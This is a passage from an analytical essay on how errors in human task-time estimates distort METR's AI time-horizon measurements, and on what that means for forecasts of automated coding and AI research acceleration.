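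The lower rows overstate the distortion in METR's chart. METR's suite contains many short tasks even when it is used to test a recent system, so the range of task lengths isn't that narrow. The formula also works best when most tasks are near the middle of the range. When lengths are spread evenly, errors in both directions balance out except near the ends, so the distortion mainly affects the leading systems, whose time horizons are close to the longest task lengths.

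If there is also a length-dependent bias, the true doubling time is b × d/λ. Leaving out failed baselines lowers b, while random error lowers λ, so their effects can cancel. If b and λ are both 0.9, for example, the true doubling time equals the recorded one, d.

### When estimates don't stretch the scale

The estimate columns assume that an estimate is the true time multiplied by a random error. But a careful estimator may also consider how long other tasks in the suite take. They might judge from a task's description that it would take 16 hours, but write down 10 because they know most tasks in the suite are shorter. If they make this adjustment perfectly, tasks estimated at 10 hours take 10 hours on average, and the same holds for every other estimate. Individual estimates still have errors, which statisticians call Berkson errors, but long estimates aren't too long on average and short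 ones aren't too short.

Real estimators probably fall in between. With pure Berkson error, actual time would rise in proportion to the estimate, with an exponent of 1. In the records from SiP, the insurance software company, the exponent was 0.87, so the developers' long estimates were still too long. METR has tasks with both an estimate and baselines and could calculate the same exponent for its own estimators, but it has published only the spread of their errors, which isn't enough to tell the two kinds of error apart.

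Estimators can also adjust too much, as the developers in Jørgensen's experiments did when their estimates for a large and a small system were much too close together. That would give a b below 1.

### Checks on the whole trend

Kwa and colleagues added random error to every human time and recalculated the date at which AI would reach a one-month horizon. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the date barely changed.

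In the algebra, adding the error of one baseline to every task over a 10,000-fold range lowers λ to about 0.92, which makes the trend look about 8% faster. That shifts the forecast for a milestone four years away by roughly four months, while the paper's 80% interval is two years wide. But the test draws a separate error for each task, so it doesn't measure the effect of many long tasks sharing the same error.

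ErnestScribbler's reanalysis covers more kinds of error, and its results match the derivations well. Systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3, as any constant bias of that size would, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Counting failed baselines raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Even if the oldest system got the smallest increase and the newest got the largest, the newest would gain 15% relative to the oldest, or a fifth of a doubling. Over the dozen or so doublings since 2019, that would shorten the doubling time by less than 2%. Over a single year with three doublings, it would shorten the doubling time from four months to about 3.75.

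Stronger baseliners may have taken on the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test for. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast, relative to an ordinary professional, as those who did the shortest, the recorded range would be one doubling too narrow. Over the 13 doublings in a 10,000-fold range, b would be about 0.92, and a measured doubling time of seven months would really be about 6.5 months. If the same difference arose between one-hour and 16-hour tasks, b would be 0.75, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 2.7 months.

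ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this. METR's contractors attempted about four tasks each on average, so the data should show who was faster than others on the same task and whether the faster people did more of the long tasks.

### How modelling choices affect the newest horizons

The horizons of the best systems are less stable than the trend as a whole. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty that discouraged steep success curves. The penalty lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. Removing it cut the horizons of some recent strong models by up to 20%. The penalty had steepened the trend, as a b above 1 would, even though the human times hadn't changed.

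In METR's note, the analyst changed the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

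The analyst tried about a dozen ways of fitting the curve, and the resulting 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. A version in which all systems share one slope predicted held-out tasks best. Most of the reasonable alternatives shortened the horizons of recent models.

The note also uses a method called SIMEX to estimate what the horizons would be without random error in human times. SIMEX adds more noise to the data, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to a data set with no noise. This correction reduced the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but had little effect on the estimates for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

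The λ formula gives a similar result. If METR's longer tasks centre on two hours, two thirds of them take between 30 minutes and eight hours, and about four in ten have estimated times, then λ is roughly 0.77. A recorded horizon of 12 hours would then correspond to a true horizon of about eight. The centre and spread are guesses, so the close agreement is partly luck. SIMEX is uncertain too. When the analyst added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. METR can't rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

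Cutting the newest horizon by 36% removes about two thirds of a doubling. That is less than 5% of the total doublings on a line drawn from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, but over a single year in which the horizon seemed to double every four months, it would lengthen the doubling time to about five months.

METR also tried a cruder correction, treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent horizons fell by only 10 to 15%. Some still exceeded eight hours, but these were extrapolations because the data no longer contained tasks that long. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a few far too high time estimates produced the long horizons.

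### A dispute over 80% horizons

Random error also distorts horizons at other success rates. It mixes easy tasks with hard ones at every recorded length, which flattens the success curve and makes the 80% horizon too short. METR suggests that its 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% longer.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) comes to the opposite conclusion, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss fitted an item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The hardest of them pull the average success rate down, so a system needs much shorter tasks to reach 80%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gave an 80% horizon of less than a minute, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

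A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model of his own gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He thinks the difference comes from the tasks with estimated times. Moss's model treated all human times as exact, so a badly wrong estimate made a task appear unusually easy or hard for its length. The statistician's model handled tasks with estimated times separately. His explanation is plausible, and Moss agreed that it could account for the shorter horizons. It also suggests that poor estimates can distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% one. In Moss's model, the two definitions of success give 80% horizons that differ tenfold, but the same 50% horizon.

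### Changing the suite from TH1 to TH1.1

METR's January 2026 update to its task suite was an unplanned test of how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on, and revised 53 others. It then recalculated the horizons of 14 models.

| Period | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
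| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row is only partly reassuring. METR didn't rerun the oldest models, so both calculations use the same horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Those three points span several years, which limits how much the long-term trend can differ between the calculations.

In the shorter periods, the new suite made progress look about 20% faster. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old tasks and 61-fold on the new ones, or 4.7 doublings compared with 5.9. For these two models, changing the suite had the same effect as a b of 1.27. METR also changed its testing software, but its comparisons suggest this explains only a small part of the change. It attributes the change to the new tasks' slightly different distribution of difficulty.

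Replacing only some of TH1's tasks changed the doubling time since 2023 by 20%, which is a reason for caution about any doubling time measured over two or three years. The new doubling time is just inside the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval shows how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1.

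There is good evidence that AI progress has sped up, but it doesn't depend on the update, as some readers thought. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay posted soon afterwards, said that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The old suite already showed a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, which is also tenfold a year. The seven-month figure covers a much longer period, so comparing it with a recent figure from the new suite mixes a change of dates with a change of tasks.

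### Too few long tasks

A few tasks can determine a leading system's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from late 2025, points out that the best models of that year had horizons of one to four hours, and that TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity puzzles. The critique suggests that Anthropic deliberately avoided training the model on hacking. If so, a weakness in cybersecurity made the model appear unable to do longer tasks.

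Small differences in score also become large differences in horizon. A commenter on the critique noted that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had overall scores of roughly 66%, 70% and 75%, but Claude Opus 4.5 had about three times the horizon of o3. The nine-point gap between those two models is about 15 of the suite's 170 tasks, before METR's weighting.

The choice of curve affects individual horizons, but it doesn't seem to create the exponential trend. The critique argues that the trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, but a METR researcher replaced that curve with a straight line and still found exponential growth. Another commenter used only tasks close to each model's horizon and got a similar trend with wider intervals. The researcher attributes the trend to METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and to models' scores on them rising steadily.

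The shortage of long tasks got worse as models improved. Cotra counted 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Researchers need tasks that a system mostly fails to find the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. When few such tasks are left, the data can rule out a short horizon but not a very long one, so the model's interval reached 66 hours.

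Adding tasks makes estimates of AI systems' horizons more precise. With the longer tasks in TH1.1, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 21 hours to 12, or from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. The estimate itself changed far less. But most of those long tasks had estimated human times, so METR relied more on guesses about how long people take. Kinniment and colleagues face the same trade-off with the week-long tasks in TH2.

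Errors in human time affect the slope more when the trend covers a shorter period. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, one of METR's researchers calculated that using only the two years since GPT-4, a third of the original period, makes the error bars on the slope three times as wide. Also using only the higher-quality tasks, as the post had done, makes them 6.9 times as wide. With so few tasks, it is hard to have both better tasks and a longer trend.

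### How misjudged long tasks can imitate acceleration

A constant b changes the slope of the trend but leaves it straight. If b is different for long tasks, the line bends, and steady progress can look like acceleration. Tom Cunningham pointed out this danger to his colleagues at METR, since a shared mistake about the long tasks would affect only the recent part of the chart.

In the following example, the true horizon doubles every six months. Recorded times are correct for tasks of up to two hours, but b is 1.5 for longer tasks, so an eight-hour task is recorded as 16 hours.

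| Month | True horizon | Recorded horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 6 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 24 | 8 hours | 16 hours |

The recorded doubling time drops from six months to four after the first year, even though AI progress has not sped up. An error in the other direction can hide a real acceleration. If the true doubling time fell from six months to four but b was 0.67 for long tasks, the chart would show a steady six months.

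An error can distort the trend even if it doesn't keep growing with task length. If every task above two hours is recorded as twice its true length, the recorded horizon doubles one extra time as it passes two hours, then returns to its old pace. This would hardly be noticeable over six years. But if it happened in a year when the recorded horizon doubled three times, the true horizon would have doubled only twice, with a doubling time of six months instead of four.

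Such an error is unlikely to explain all of the recent acceleration. b would have to be about 1.9 to turn a true doubling time of seven months into a recorded one of 3.6 months. If the chart showed a system advancing from two-hour to 40-hour tasks, it would really have reached tasks of less than ten hours. METR's staff often misjudge individual tasks by a factor of three, but estimates that are four times too long on average would be a very large mistake for them to share. A smaller error could still make a real acceleration look twice as strong.

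### Several growth curves fit the same data

If a modest bias can change the trend's shape, it is hard to tell from the chart what kind of growth it shows. Moss found that the data are not enough to determine this even when the human times are taken as exact. Using TH1.1, Moss fitted four curves for the growth of AI ability: a steady rise (which means exponential growth in the horizon), an accelerating rise, a flexible power law and a curve that eventually levels off.

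All four curves fitted the existing results about equally well, including when Moss added the older models, but their forecasts differed greatly. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, and the other three gave these average dates for reaching it.

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
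| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Accelerating | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |

The doubling time for the steady curve was 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Moss warns that this interval is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the human times. The intervals in the table are too narrow for the same reason.

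METR's November 2026 results favour the faster curves. A horizon of one working week that doubles every 3.6 months reaches one month around the middle of 2027, well before the steady curve's interval begins. But those results come from TH2, where the times for the longest tasks are estimates. If the estimates are all twice as long as they should be, the horizon reaches one month 3.6 months later, still before the steady curve's interval. If the overestimate grows with task length, the pace is overstated too, and the steady curve could still be right.

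The trend may also accelerate for real. Cotra argues that a project of several months is often a collection of shorter jobs that a team can divide up, whereas an hour of debugging is hard to split. An AI system that can reliably do two-week tasks and keep good records might then manage much longer projects without becoming much more capable. She doubts that this will work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well may itself take two months. If it works even in part, the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. Overestimates of how long the longest tasks take would produce the same curve, and researchers could distinguish the two explanations only by timing people on some of those tasks.

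## Forecasts of transformative AI that rest on human time

To get a date for transformative AI from a growth curve for the time horizon, forecasters have to decide how long a horizon would be enough. That depends on what people can do in a given length of time, and less is known about this for longer lengths of time.

### The extrapolation to one month

Kwa and colleagues chose a target of one working month, or 167 hours, the length Ngo had used for his one-month AGI. In a month, one person can write a substantial piece of software. A newcomer can also learn a codebase in that time, so an AI system that could do month-long jobs might pick up much of the context that METR's tasks leave out. When Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line, it reached one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

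Going from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings. If each takes 207 days, starting from o3's release in April 2025, the last doubling would end in late 2028. The fitted line gives a later date, around 2030, because o3 was already above it. With the 109-day doubling time of models released since 2024, the date would be spring 2027. The choice of years to fit moved the forecast by about three years, whereas labels that were all wrong by a factor of two would have moved it by seven months at most.

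### How the forecasts have done so far

Progress has stayed close to the faster trend. In November 2026, the best models have a time horizon of about a working week, two doublings short of a month. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months immediately, they would reach a month in early 2028, before the original interval begins. The date would fall inside that interval only if the pace dropped and METR's estimates for week-long tasks were also about twice as long as they should be.

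Cotra started her January 2026 forecast from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. By March she thought the forecast was much too low and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if they could still be measured.

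Her January guess now looks too low and her March correction too high, each by about one doubling. If a 40-hour horizon in November keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be around 50 hours at the end of December. The comparison is rough because METR replaced the task suite in between, and nobody has timed enough people on the new long tasks to rule out a true figure of 20 or 80 hours instead of 40.

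The essay *METR Time Horizons* made a forecast that failed more clearly. It attributed the recent growth in horizons to AI companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It predicted that this expansion would run into limits on computing power and that the doubling time would return to seven months during 2026 or 2027, but there is no sign of that yet. If growth did not slow, it predicted horizons of about six months by early 2028, and the current pace leads to almost the same date.

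### The AI Futures Model

A one-month horizon on software tasks would not necessarily transform the economy. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts more demanding milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The original AI Futures Model, released at the end of 2025, used METR's data to date this milestone. It treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The forecaster chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the function gives the effective compute required. The model then simulates how quickly developers reach that level, including the help they get from AI. Later stages model the automation of "research taste", the judgment of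 which experiments are worth running, and the resulting feedback up to superintelligence. Because the first stage uses human time estimates, the dates for all later stages depend on them too.

The required horizon is very long. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, initially thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, and in spring 2026 he cut this to one year. Few programming jobs take one person a year, but the required horizon also has to allow for the gap between METR's self-contained tasks and an engineer's real work. It is therefore a guess about both how hard the real work is and how much harder it is than a benchmark task that takes a person the same time.

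The model's most sensitive assumption is whether each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. If the first doubling takes d months and each one takes g times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

months, or n × d if g is exactly 1. A 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about eight, so a one-year requirement is roughly eight doublings away and a three-year one nine and a half. The table starts from November 2026 with a first doubling of 3.6 months.

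| Each doubling takes | 80% horizon of one year | 80% horizon of three years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | early 2028 | spring 2028 |
| 10% less | summer 2028 | autumn 2028 |
| The same | spring 2029 | autumn 2029 |
| 10% more | spring 2030 | spring 2031 |
| 20% more | autumn 2031 | late 2033 |

Cutting the required time horizon from three years to one hardly changes the forecast date if doublings get easier, but brings it forward by about two years if each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The parameter g, which sets whether doublings get easier or harder, has an even larger effect in the full model. In his January note for METR, Kwa says that g alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

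There is a good argument that g must eventually fall below 1. An AI that could do everything people do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a steady pace never becomes infinite. If g is 0.9 and the first doubling takes 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings take 36 months in total. But the argument doesn't establish when doublings start to speed up, and we can't tell from METR's data either, because errors in the human times for long tasks can look like acceleration. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to the times for long tasks, which are the least reliable.

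### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa thinks that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use the time horizon at all. It forecasts f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v(log(C × S) − log E))

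Here C is computing power and S is the efficiency of the algorithms, so C × S is effective compute. E is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads as AI improves. People do only the remaining tasks, so L researchers get through as much work as L/(1 − f) would without AI. If AI does half the tasks, that doubles their output. Their work then raises S:

rate of growth of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

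The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β makes further improvements harder to find as the algorithms get better.

Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year, and that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together, these two trends increase effective compute 13-fold a year. In a simplified calculation that starts at 40% automation and assumes that going from 50% to 73% takes a 20-fold increase in effective compute, AI reaches 99% in late 2031. The full simulation also accounts for automation speeding up research, diminishing returns, and slower growth in computing power later on. Its median forecast is 2032.

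In the simplified calculation, lowering the starting share from 50% to 25% delays the date by a little over a year. Varying v across the range Kwa considers plausible gives dates from late 2028 to early 2034. In his sensitivity analysis, Kwa also finds that v matters much more than the starting share.

This model still depends on human time, because f is a guess based on how much faster AI makes researchers. To measure f better, Kwa suggests judging the difficulty of real coding sessions against tasks of known length. For v, he suggests time horizons corrected for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Leaving out the time horizon makes the forecast less sensitive to one doubtful parameter, but replacing the guesses with data would bring back many of the problems of timing people.

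### Measuring speed-ups instead of horizons

The AI Futures Project came to agree with some of Kwa's objections. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now also estimate when the milestone will arrive from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. They give uplift the most weight.

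In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, assumed that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

But uplift is also a judgment about human time. A programmer who reports a fourfold speed-up is estimating how long the work would have taken without AI, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Lifland and colleagues know that surveys of Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate uplift. They argue that the growth rate is still informative unless the exaggeration has grown, because a constant bias doesn't change the growth rate. But the forecast also depends on the starting level. If the true uplift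 in August was 1.2, near the top of what METR's newer trial measured, the date moves to spring 2029.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found reassuring. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the forecasters concede that their existing views may have influenced their choices. The forecasters also gave different median dates for the Automated Coder: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, whose 90th percentile was 2070.

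### What a year-long task would mean

Forecasts that require a one-year horizon depend on "a task that takes a person a year" having a clear meaning, but almost nobody has timed such tasks. At METR's usual wages, 32 attempts at month-long tasks would cost roughly $270,000 to $530,000, which a well-funded organisation could pay. The same number of attempts at year-long tasks would cost $3 million to $6 million, and the AI horizon would have doubled three more times by the time the first person finished.

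A long time horizon is also hard to define, and money wouldn't solve that. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most work that takes months involves other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager over those years, or would have to do the whole job without feedback. METR has no tasks in which a system works with a person over many exchanges, so neither reading is right or wrong.

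Long projects are also usually team projects, which is why Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. Suppose a job that takes one person 40 hours takes a team 20, and a project that takes one person 2,000 hours takes a team 200. An AI system that advances from the job to the project has doubled its horizon 5.6 times in individual working time, but only 3.3 times in team time. Both scales are defensible, and they would give very different doubling times for the same progress.

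How precisely a task is specified matters as much as its length. Cotra points out that by March 2026 AI agents had written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, either of which would take a person weeks or months. The best measured horizon at the time was about 12 hours. Both jobs had unusually exact specifications. In an ordinary long project, much of the work is finding out what to build, and two people given the same vague brief may end up doing different tasks.

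The human time for a long project also depends partly on how fast the person learns, since someone who starts a year-long project as a newcomer finishes it as an expert. *METR Time Horizons* lists continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, among AI's open problems. An AI system without it could do each week of a project well in isolation and still fail at the whole, or it could compensate with good notes and its enormous general knowledge. We can't determine which from tests on week-long tasks.

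### Does fast growth make the errors irrelevant?

Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that it makes no difference whether a model's true time horizon is 12 or 16 hours, and that policymakers should watch the slope of the trend. He is right about that example, because the gap is less than half a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the current pace.

A sceptical analysis published by Epoch AI in 2025 also puts more trust in the slope than in the level, but questions how far either extends beyond software. It cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, who applied the idea of a time horizon to chess. On that scale, computers would have had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s and would have horizons of decades today. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, and nobody knows how well a person would play after thinking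 for ten years. It still illustrates how a time horizon can keep growing after it no longer describes anything people do.

Emails take far less than an hour to write, but AI hadn't automated them. According to the analysis, this is because an email depends on things the AI doesn't know, such as whether the recipient wants the job on offer or what two people agreed in a conversation last week. Reliability is another obstacle. Extending METR's curve from 50% to 99% success shortens the horizon about a hundredfold, which would turn a working week into 24 minutes. METR can't check this figure. Kwa estimates that doing so would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

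When growth is fast, a constant bias in human time estimates shifts forecast dates only slightly, so the forecast for month-long tasks is fairly reliable. Fast growth doesn't help much with a forecast that depends on year-long tasks. A known kind of error can delay a date by a certain number of doublings, but nobody can say how many doublings separate a benchmark task from a job whose length has no agreed definition. The trend is still evidence that AI is improving quickly. Using it to predict when human programming will end requires a conversion from benchmark tasks to jobs that no one has tested.

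### Evidence from research at Anthropic

If AI is already speeding up AI research, forecasters can measure the speedup directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

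The main published evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which doesn't use human time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

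Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the case in full. Much of the public evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and the time horizon has the same weakness. But if badly judged long tasks were the only reason for the apparent speed-up in AI progress, an index that ignores task length shouldn't show a speed-up.

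Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she arrives at a speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of twelve times.

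The reported twelvefold gain is an estimate of human time, so it warrants the same caution as other such estimates. Cotra's tenfold estimate doesn't rely on it, but each step in her calculation adds uncertainty, and she says the true figure could plausibly be much higher or lower. If her estimate is right, Kwa's model greatly underestimates progress so far. In his formula, a tenfold gain means that AI does 90% of the tasks, a level that the simplified calculation above reaches only in early 2029.

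The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update puts the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. METR's findings imply that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model gave less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

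The simple methods behind the revision extend trends in research taste, self-reported uplift and the share of Anthropic's research that AI does, not METR's time horizon. Most give dates in the second half of 2027 or the first half of 2028. Running the old model and keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration gives February 2027. The methods aren't independent, because several start from the same assessment of one company. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are among those who also brought their dates forward, though many sceptics remain.

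The new evidence doesn't fit the time horizon perfectly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and the best models reached about a working week a year later. That is three doublings, or one every four months, which is no faster than METR measured for 2024 and 2025. Over roughly the same year, however, the index rose 1.4 times as fast as before for all developers and 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic.

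Part of the difference may come from Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR's public chart leaves out. The estimates for week-long tasks may also be too short, in which case the horizon has grown faster than it seems. A third possibility is that each doubling is getting harder for AI, which is the opposite of what the most aggressive forecasts assume. The last two explanations have opposite implications for when AI will reach a year-long horizon.
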